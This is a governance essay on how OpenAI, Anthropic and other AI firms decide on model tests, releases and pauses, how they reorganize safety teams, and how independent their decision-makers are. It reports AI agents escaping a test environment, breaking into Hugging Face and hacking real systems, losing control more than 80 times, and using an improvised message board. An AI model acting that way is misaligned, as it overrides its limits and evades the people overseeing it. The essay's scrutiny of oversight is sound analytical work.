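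The launch went ahead as planned. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework still sets no minimum time for testing, so the same thing could happen again without anyone breaking a rule.

### Who had authority over the tests of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public record suggests that people well below the level of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decided to keep testing. Nobody has shown that an executive overruled a safety body before the breakout.

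OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive or a designate the final decision on deployments, but running a test is not a deployment, and the company seems to have had no clear rule about who could stop a test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to clarify "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", when staff should escalate a concern, and who then has to act on it.

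On-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert described earlier (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Another team had noticed warning signs a month earlier, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp how serious the signs were. Testing then resumed. OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart.

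This evidence is fairly strong because OpenAI published it against its own interest. But it is incomplete, since a company that investigates itself can choose which decisions to describe.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that the breach resulted from OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models "without proper oversight". It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state still has to prove these allegations.

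The complaint's introduction attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole rather than to a particular executive or committee. But the defendants include both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The SSC is a committee of the foundation, so the case could reveal what SSC members knew about the tests and whether they could have stopped them.

California is suing OpenAI under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a court order against OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted a very large number of violations. A court order could matter more, especially if it specified who must approve dangerous tests.

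OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed out that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't explain who was in charge of the tests. OpenAI also gave no specific answer in July when Fortune (2026) asked whether the models involved had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

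Other states had less direct ways to influence the testing. A group of attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could legally refuse, though it might not want to refuse officials who could sue.

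### When caution prevailed

Companies have also held models back when they could have made money by releasing them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities, instead of putting it on general sale. Its safety policy left decisions of this kind to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so management was restraining itself. (The US government's order to withdraw two Anthropic models that June was a different matter, because the company had no choice.)

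A company loses sales when it restricts a release, but the restriction can also be good publicity. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous, and the decision brought it enormous attention. The Decoder treats this as successful marketing and notes that two students replicated the model's performance within months. The replication shows that one company's caution may cause only a short delay if others can build the same thing, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere.

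A company's caution is more convincing when it sets back the company's own work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It decided case by case which work could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. OpenAI said the pause had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

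These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI made them after a breach it could not ignore. An earlier pause is better evidence of how the company acts without public pressure. Before July 20, it had suspended internal access to a model that could work on its own for long periods, built new safeguards, and restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

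*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that OpenAI announced the end of the pause one day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The company had deliberately switched off its deployment safeguards for the tests that led to the breach. The safeguards could not protect anyone in a test that ran without them, though OpenAI may well have been right that they worked. The company had also decided on its own when to begin and end the pause.

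The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is more encouraging, because OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led to it. Even more encouraging, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified under oath that the committee had formally requested two delays. Those are the only examples here of a body outside management asking for more time and getting it.

### Why the public cases are a biased sample

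Outsiders hear about a disputed safety decision only if someone has a reason to reveal it and is able to. That makes it impossible to estimate from the known cases how often executives overrule their safety staff.

Suppose safety staff across the industry object to 20 releases, and executives overrule ten of the objections and accept the other ten, delaying those releases. If five of the overruled objections leak but only one of the accepted ones becomes public, executives appear to overrule their staff five times out of six. If companies instead announce five of the delays and only one overruled objection leaks, executives appear to overrule their staff one time out of six, even though they made the same decisions in both cases.

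OpenAI probably looks worse than its competitors partly because Musk's lawsuit put its former directors and executives under oath. No comparable trial has done the same for Google, Meta or xAI. Murati might never have described her disagreement with Altman in public if a lawyer had not asked her about it. The lack of similar stories about other companies is weak evidence that they treat their safety bodies better.

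Harm also draws attention to decisions that would otherwise be forgotten. If the tests of June 2026 had caused no harm, nobody outside OpenAI would have cared that on-call staff let them continue. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows about only some of these incidents, and even less about who decided what to do in each.

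The Hugging Face breach gave other companies a reason to look for similar problems, and in the weeks that followed, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing (Axios). A survey of public incidents conducted in early July would have missed these cases.

Cautious decisions also go unreported. A company has little reason to announce that it dropped a risky project before anyone had heard of it or delayed an unannounced launch by two weeks. Even the SSC's two formal delays became public only because Kolter testified about them.

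Cases in which nobody objected are the hardest to find. An advisory group that expects to be overruled may recommend whatever it thinks the chief executive will accept, and its records will then contain no disagreement. The records could look the same for a group that works well with a careful chief executive.

Companies could correct some of this bias without revealing secrets. Each year they could publish how many releases their safety body reviewed, how often it asked for more tests or a delay, and how often management refused. OpenAI already keeps a record of the SAG's decisions, so counting them should not take long.

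## What happens when safety bodies are reorganized or disbanded?

AI companies have closed, merged or split up many safety teams since 2019, but hardly any of those teams could stop a release. Most did research or gave advice. Closing one usually leaves the same executives deciding on releases, but it can change what they hear about a model beforehand.

OpenAI has the longest public record of such changes:

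| Date | Team or post | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment team | Research | Closed |
| July 2024 | Head of preparedness | Led risk testing and advice | First holder moved to other work |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team | Advice | Closed |
| About March 2025 | Head of preparedness | Led risk testing and advice | Second holder left the post |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team | Promoted the company's mission | Closed |
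| July 2026 | Safety teams | Research, testing and safeguards | Placed under a vice president of research and safety |
| Late July 2026 | Preparedness team | Risk testing and advice | Split by subject; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

None of them had the final say on a release.

### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs.

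Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research. Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The team did research, so closing it did not take away anyone's vote on safety decisions. Later that month OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which made recommendations and could not replace 25 researchers. Fortune (2024) misleadingly described it as a new team with the same responsibilities.

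In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how to handle increasingly powerful AI, and gave no reason, according to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was resigning at the time, and the other members moved to different teams. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry (NBC DFW, carrying a CNBC report).

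When Brundage left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI. Other employees could still tell management this, but they would have to do it while doing another job.

### Three heads of preparedness

The Preparedness team had the best access to the people in charge. Under the framework OpenAI published in December 2023, the team tested models, forecast risks and sent a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It could also ask the SAG for an urgent review, but it had no veto.

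Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, was OpenAI's first head of preparedness. In July 2024, the company moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it fits with how heavily the post depended on its holder's standing.

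Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the post, then left it in about March 2025. The public found out about three weeks later, when he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put "all governance" under the SAG, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread the preparedness work across several teams.

In the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the rules on decision-making no longer mention a Preparedness team or a monthly report to the board. They let an unspecified "we" request an urgent review, a right the old text gave to the team. OpenAI also dropped a promise to consult the board when it appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The chief executive's power stayed the same, but the directors lost a regular source of information about how he might be using it.

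In December 2025 Sam Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness. Fortune (2025) described Mądry as the previous head, although Candela had held the post after him. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). By then the company had gone about ten months without a publicly named head.

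### The changes of 2026

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team existed for about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission, which is a different job from technical research, although several outlets have called the team the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other teams in early 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, Gizmodo reports, a few days before news broke that the head of safety systems was also leaving.

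Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024. Saachi Jain took over his job on an interim basis, and the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Agarwal, who had chaired the SAG in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. An update to Constantin's article on the report, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

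In both accounts, senior staff inside existing teams handle separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether that still counts as a Preparedness team, but this matters less than who assesses the risks across subjects together. A model slightly below the threshold in both cybersecurity and self-improvement might be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. On OpenAI's account, Jain presumably makes that combined assessment while also running the rest of the safety organization. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) reported that a head of preparedness was still in post on July 11, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't mention one.

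### Closures and failed bids at other companies

DeepMind's founders sought something much stronger than a safety team. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed who the members were. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had turned them down. This is the only case here about the power to decide. Had the founders succeeded, Google might not have been free to move DeepMind's responsibility team into its global affairs organization in August 2026.

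Google's external advisory council of 2019 had no power beyond giving advice. Google announced its eight members on March 26 and dissolved it on April 4, before it had advised on anything. Thousands of employees had objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google said the council could not work as intended in that environment.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. According to a March 2023 Platformer report, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules.

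Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most members to generative AI products, saying this would bring them closer to the technology they worked on.

### The argument for merging safety into research

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the usual reason for reorganizing safety teams. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except approve it or cause a conflict, while a safety researcher who helps plan the training can ask for a different design months earlier, when it is easier to change. Companies also want to avoid having two teams run the same tests.

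Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Suppose a tester thinks that Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, needs another month of study. If safety has its own head who reports to the chief executive, he hears the objection from someone with no launch date to meet. If the tester's boss is also responsible for progress on new models, she may decide herself, and the chief executive may never learn of the objection.

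Critics also worry that reorganizing or disbanding a safety team loses knowledge, because the people who ran last year's tests know which results looked odd and what the company promised to do about them. But having separate teams did not guarantee that OpenAI kept track of such things. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Separate teams were not assured of resources either. The Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised.

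#### What happened afterwards

The critics' best evidence is the drop in staffing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August. He is a critic of the company and was estimating from outside, but Fortune also named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. The reorganization may not have caused these departures. Leike and Sutskever resigned before OpenAI disbanded their team, so the team closed partly because people had left.

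More safety staff left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, quit and called for AI laboratories to be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers. They say the company punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Either way, OpenAI lost people whose knowledge is hard to replace. One had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and another had helped lead the work on safety cases.

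Research held up better than the critics feared. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and the SAG, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs, which include work on tests for misalignment and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI was therefore still paying for alignment research more than two years after it closed Superalignment, and it published a proposal on safety cases in September 2026.

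**Release practice** at OpenAI has been mixed. In April 2025, weeks after Candela left his post, the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. But it had also released its deep research tool weeks before the matching safety report, while Candela was still in post. In July 2025, when it had no named head of preparedness, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution.

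Events since July 2026 also give Chen's argument some support. Under the new reporting line, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. But both decisions came soon after a very public breach, when OpenAI would probably have been more cautious under any structure.

The breach is poor evidence against the July changes, because the warning signs appeared in May and June. It is somewhat better evidence against the older decision to spread preparedness work across teams. Axios reports that one internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board a month before responders traced an alert to the same board. A central team might have connected the two observations, but it might also have missed them, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had underestimated the model and was not monitoring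 it.

### The same framework with different people

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, and the company changed most of its safety leadership in the 16 months that followed without having to edit a word:

| Role in the framework | April 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Sam Altman or his designate | The same |
| Chair of the SAG | Sandhini Agarwal | Not named in the framework; Agarwal has left |
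| "Safety organization leader" | Probably Johannes Heidecke | Probably Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese |

The framework describes roles and names nobody, which makes sense because a company shouldn't need a new safety policy each time someone resigns. But a reader who compared the April 2025 and August 2026 texts would have found the same promises and no sign that different people were keeping them.

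OpenAI's older framework listed Superalignment among the teams that would help recommend safeguards. OpenAI did not replace that text until 11 months after it closed the team, so anyone relying on the document in early 2025 would have thought the team still had this role, when its researchers had moved to other work or left.

OpenAI tends to announce appointments, but news of removals and closures has come from the press or from the people leaving. Altman announced the creation of the Mission Alignment team and the hiring of Scandinaro. The Information reported Mądry's move, Candela and Brundage wrote their own posts, Platformer broke the news of Mission Alignment's end, and Wired obtained Heidecke's memo.

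The law does little to constrain these reorganizations. California's 30-day notice rule covers changes to a company's framework, so it doesn't apply to a new reporting line if the framework never described the old one. OpenAI's framework no longer promises its directors a monthly report from the Preparedness team. If it did, OpenAI could not have split up the team without breaking that promise, assigning the report to another team, or publishing an edit. Google's framework has the same gap now that it no longer names its councils.

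Anthropic has promised to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which gives the post some protection because the company would have to amend a public document to abolish it. OpenAI could make the same commitment for its head of preparedness. It could also announce any change of holder within a few days and say whom the new one reports to.

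## Should the chief executive have the last word?

Chief executives should be free to stop a release, but they probably shouldn't be able to approve one alone. OpenAI's framework lets Sam Altman, or someone he designates, go ahead against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Anthropic's lets Dario Amodei go ahead only if the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees. Directors at both companies can step in, but neither framework guarantees they will hear about an ordinary release beforehand.

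Google and Meta fit this pattern less closely. Google has not said who sits on its deciding body, and Meta gives the decision to its Chief AI Officer. But the same arguments apply to any executive who both runs the business and approves its models.

### The case for the chief executive

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defends the arrangement directly in its framework, but the reasons they give for other rules supply much of the case.

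One argument for giving the chief executive the last word is that one person is easier to hold responsible than a group. If five people vote for a release that goes wrong, each can blame the other four. The EU's code of practice similarly makes executives responsible for the risks their own work creates. However, the fines described earlier fall on companies, so a chief executive mainly risks losing their job and reputation, and Altman got his job back after being dismissed.

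Chief executives also have a broader view than the teams that test models. Anthropic argues in its current policy that what matters is the total risk from all developers, and that the world could become less safe if one company pauses while careless competitors continue. If that is right, test results alone aren't enough to decide whether to release a model. Someone also has to judge what competitors will do and how much safety research the company could lose by falling behind, and a team that tests for biological risks is not well placed to make those judgments.

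But a chief executive knows only what other people pass on. In February 2025, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned that without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the warning reached Amodei in a Slack message days before the planned release. By contrast, leaders dealing with a security problem at OpenAI in July 2026 did not grasp how serious the earlier warning signs were.

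To keep decisions fast, OpenAI doesn't let its advisory group block one by failing to finish its review. Control of resources matters at least as much as speed, because advisers can recommend more safety work but can't make anyone do it. In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). No frontier company's published rules give a safety committee the power to reassign staff like this.

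The legal argument is weaker than it appears. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires a corporation's board to manage the business or direct those who do. Directors may rely on expert advice, but they can't hand their duty to a group of advisers. This is a good reason not to give an advisory group the final decision, but it doesn't support giving that decision to the chief executive, whose authority comes from the board.

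### The case against

The most common objection to giving the chief executive the last word on safety is that the same person also has to keep up with competitors. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted in February 2024 that voluntary governance would work only for a time, and that competitive pressure would take over as companies approached human-level AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in August 2026, telling Axios that market pressures would help determine how long such efforts lasted (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

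The companies partly agree. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive defended dropping the company's old pause pledge by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Chief executives also face some pressure from staff and recruits to prioritize safety. Freedman thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Amodei writes that other companies become much more interested in a particular safety practice when a few new recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. This pressure is a real check because skilled staff are scarce, but it works only if they know what the chief executive decided.

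A second objection is that advisers may hesitate to oppose someone who controls their careers. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. Critics of the company's reorganizations worry that safety staff are no longer independent enough to delay a product.

Coggins and colleagues make the third objection, that nobody else has to agree with the chief executive, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They examined what the framework demands, encourages and allows, and found that it allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

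Under OpenAI's strictest rule, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, the safeguards may have been excellent, but the framework did not require anyone other than Altman or his designate to agree that they were good enough.

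The paper's title is too strong a description of OpenAI today. The paper covers the April 2025 text of the framework, but that October the attorneys general secured the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The committee doesn't have to use that power, though, and if it doesn't, the framework still guarantees very little.

Anthropic has accepted a version of this third objection in a related area. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers restrict how insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", use powerful internal models. The recommendation covers misuse inside a company rather than release decisions, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. Still, a company that wants a check on its chief executive's use of a model has some reason to want one on his power to release it.

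### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was holding back several kinds of work. The six-week delay applies only to training, but some news reports described all of this work as a six-week delay to the release of one model.

| What Anthropic held back | Terms | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Some launches pushed back, with no fixed date | Better misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous use |
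| Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use during further testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of the next generation | Moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security to satisfy Anthropic |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | An experimental wait after training | 14 days, which Anthropic may extend |

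Anthropic's release pause had already begun when the public heard of it. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused" general releases because its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

#### Who decided, and did the policy require it?

Amodei wrote that "we" had made these decisions, and news reports attribute them to him or to the company. There is no public sign that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust voted on them. Management could have acted alone, because the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no procedure for a pause.

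The RSP does not seem to have required the release pause. Its closest rule is a promise to keep the company's filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That minimum is fixed, whereas Amodei was applying a higher standard that rises with the model's ability. Anthropic had met the automated research threshold three weeks earlier, but its plans for that threshold do not include a pause either.

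The training delay was voluntary too. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused it, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic's emphasis had been different in June, when it argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

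#### Who can end it?

The same managers can probably end the pause. Anthropic has not published a score that its classifiers must reach, and its own leaders will judge in January whether they are "satisfied". Under the RSP, the RSO would have to approve a decision to resume releases, but the board and the trust would have to approve it only if marginal risk analysis played a major role.

Outsiders may not know when a company is pausing. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later, the company revealed it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. The two statements may be consistent, since a company can pause without thinking its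 policy requires it. But anyone who read only the first would have had the wrong impression of what Anthropic was doing.

#### How good a test was it?

The pause supports the argument about speed and resources. Anthropic delayed its largest project and reassigned more than 100 people without waiting for an accident or a long committee process. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The actual delay will be somewhat shorter because continuing smaller experiments will let the company "make up some (but far from all)" of the time, according to a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

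The decision is much weaker evidence that a chief executive can resist investors. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors did not punish the decision, though they may not have been rewarding it either. Nolan notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which could also have moved the price.

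The pause also leaves the main objection untested. Critics worry about a chief executive who wants to release a model when his advisers do not, but here the chief executive wanted to wait. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. If he is right, one good decision is weak evidence of how it will make the next. A better test would come if Amodei judged the classifiers good enough in January and the people who built them disagreed.

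### Four ways to limit the power

A company can limit its chief executive's authority without taking it away. It could require a second signature, require written reasons when the chief executive rejects advice, notify the board before a release, or let the board reverse the chief executive's decision. The table shows what the companies' published rules provide.

| Company | Second signature | Written reasons for rejecting advice | Notice to the board before release | Board power to reverse |
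|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, from the RSO | No, but the board receives the internal criticism of a Risk Report | No, unless marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Ordinary authority over management |
| OpenAI | None in the framework; the SSC has an approval right of unclear scope | Partly: a written justification for accepting a model's risks | Not guaranteed, though the SSC reviews at least some models first | Yes, and the SSC can halt a release |
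| Google DeepMind | Unclear, because the deciding body's members are not public | None published | None published | None specific to releases |
| Meta | No, though two officers assign the risk class | Partly: a public report on why it released the model | None published | None specific to releases |

#### A second signature

A second signature is the only one of the four that stops a release automatically when someone objects. How much it helps depends on whether the second person thinks independently. Suppose that a chief executive would wrongly approve 20 out of every 100 dangerous models. If a second officer is equally fallible but makes separate mistakes, only four of the 100 get both signatures. If that officer simply follows the chief executive three times out of four, 16 get through, and the second signature has achieved very little. (These numbers are invented.)

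Requiring a second signature also delays more safe models. If two people decide independently and each wrongly blocks 10 out of 100 safe models, together they would block 19. That seems justified when the danger is a biological weapon and the delay is usually a few more weeks of testing. It would be too much delay for every minor update, so a company could require the second signature only for models that have reached a threshold or might have.

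#### Written reasons

Requiring the chief executive to give written reasons for rejecting safety advice can't block a decision, but it takes little effort. In the first section's example, the chief executive rejected a recommendation to test the imaginary model Heron for another month, partly because a competitor was about to launch. He might have hesitated if he'd had to write that down and send it to the directors. Lawyers would probably turn many such statements into safe, general language. A company could make that harder by requiring an answer to each specific objection and letting the advisers attach a reply.

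OpenAI already comes close to this, but the written justification it requires can omit the advisers' opposition to a release.

#### Notice and reversal

Advance notice and the power to reverse a decision work best together, because directors can't stop a launch they haven't heard about. Anthropic could restore the advance notice it dropped in 2026 by changing "promptly" back to "before moving forward" in its policy.

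OpenAI has the stronger power of reversal because its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. OpenAI could make that power more reliable by guaranteeing the SSC a minimum time to review a release, such as five working days, and by telling it whenever the chief executive has rejected the advisory group's recommendation. Part-time directors could then concentrate on the few releases over which the people who knew the model best had disagreed.

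None of these limits should apply to a decision to stop a model. If a pause needed two signatures and a week's notice, a dangerous model could keep running in the meantime. OpenAI already lets its on-call teams pause a dangerous test. It could let any one of several people stop a model and require at least two to restart it.

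## How independent are the people who decide?

The people with the most power over releases at Anthropic and OpenAI are not very independent. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve Risk Reports. The two people publicly known to have held the officer's post are co-founders who each own about $20 billion in shares. OpenAI's chief executive, or his designate, appoints the Safety Advisory Group that reviews the company's models. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no Anthropic shares, but they can't stop an ordinary release.

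Five questions help to test how independent someone is:

1. Who appoints them?
2. Who can dismiss them?
3. Who sets their pay?
4. What financial stake do they have in the result?
5. Do they also run the work they are judging?

Asking who appoints, dismisses and pays a decision-maker shows who could punish them for an unwelcome answer. A financial stake or a second job can bias a decision-maker even if nobody threatens them, because it affects which answer they hope to find.

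| Test | RSO | SAG members | Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | LTBT trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | No rule in Anthropic's policy | Chief executive or designate | Presumably the OpenAI Foundation's board | Existing trustees, who consult the company |
| Dismissal | No rule in Anthropic's policy | Chief executive or designate can decline to renew one-year terms | Presumably the foundation's board | Trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague after one year |
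| Pay | No rule in Anthropic's policy | OpenAI, as their employer | The foundation must report what it pays directors | Only for time and service |
| Stake | About $20 billion each for the two known holders | Probably equity, like other staff | Must ignore stockholders' financial interests | None |
| Runs the work? | Yes, if Jared Kaplan still holds the post | The framework doesn't name the members | All but the chair help direct the company | No |

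### The Responsible Scaling Officer's shares

Kaplan, who became RSO in October 2024, held about 242.4 million Anthropic shares and options at the end of September 2026. Sam McCandlish, the first RSO, held 231.8 million. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures from the company's prospectus. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing share price of $88.91 on November 20, which would make Kaplan's holding worth about $21.5 billion and McCandlish's $20.6 billion. Both values are somewhat too high because exercising options costs money. The founders may also own fewer shares now, since the October prospectus listed all seven as sellers but left the amounts blank.

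Dario Amodei's holding is within 1% of Kaplan's. If Kaplan is still the RSO, the two people who must approve a Risk Report gain or lose almost the same amount whenever the share price moves.

A large shareholder has a reason to be careful, because a disaster could destroy the company, but shareholders can lose only what they own, and other people bear the rest of the harm. Suppose a release would raise a company's value by 2% but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. Someone with a $21.5 billion stake would gain $430 million from the release, against an expected loss of about $22 million. The shareholder would expect to profit from the release even if the catastrophe would kill thousands of people.

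Money is not the founders' only motive. Lichtenberg reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave Kaplan with about $4.3 billion. The pledge weakens the personal financial incentive but doesn't remove it, and a founder who wants to fund good causes can give more if the share price is high.

Kaplan's research job may affect his independence as much as his shares do. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. If Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, he both helps lead that research and judges whether it has crossed the threshold for automated research.

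Anthropic holds the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to a much stricter standard. The people who conduct a review, and everyone above them in their organization, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. No co-founder could meet this standard, and it would be unreasonable to expect any employee to have no financial tie to their employer. But Anthropic could hire an RSO who is paid in cash instead of shares, and let directors elected by the LTBT set the salary.

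The board that oversees these executives has close ties to them too. Its chair, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the founders' joint company holds most of the votes. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or an independent committee that sets executives' pay, though Anthropic may choose to have both.

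### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI's chief executive or his designate appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and decides whether to renew their appointments. OpenAI pays their salaries, and they probably own equity too, like many other staff. The Preparedness Framework doesn't name the members, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them also run teams that build the models.

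Although the SAG only advises, a timid recommendation from it could also mislead the SSC, which may lack the staff to check it.

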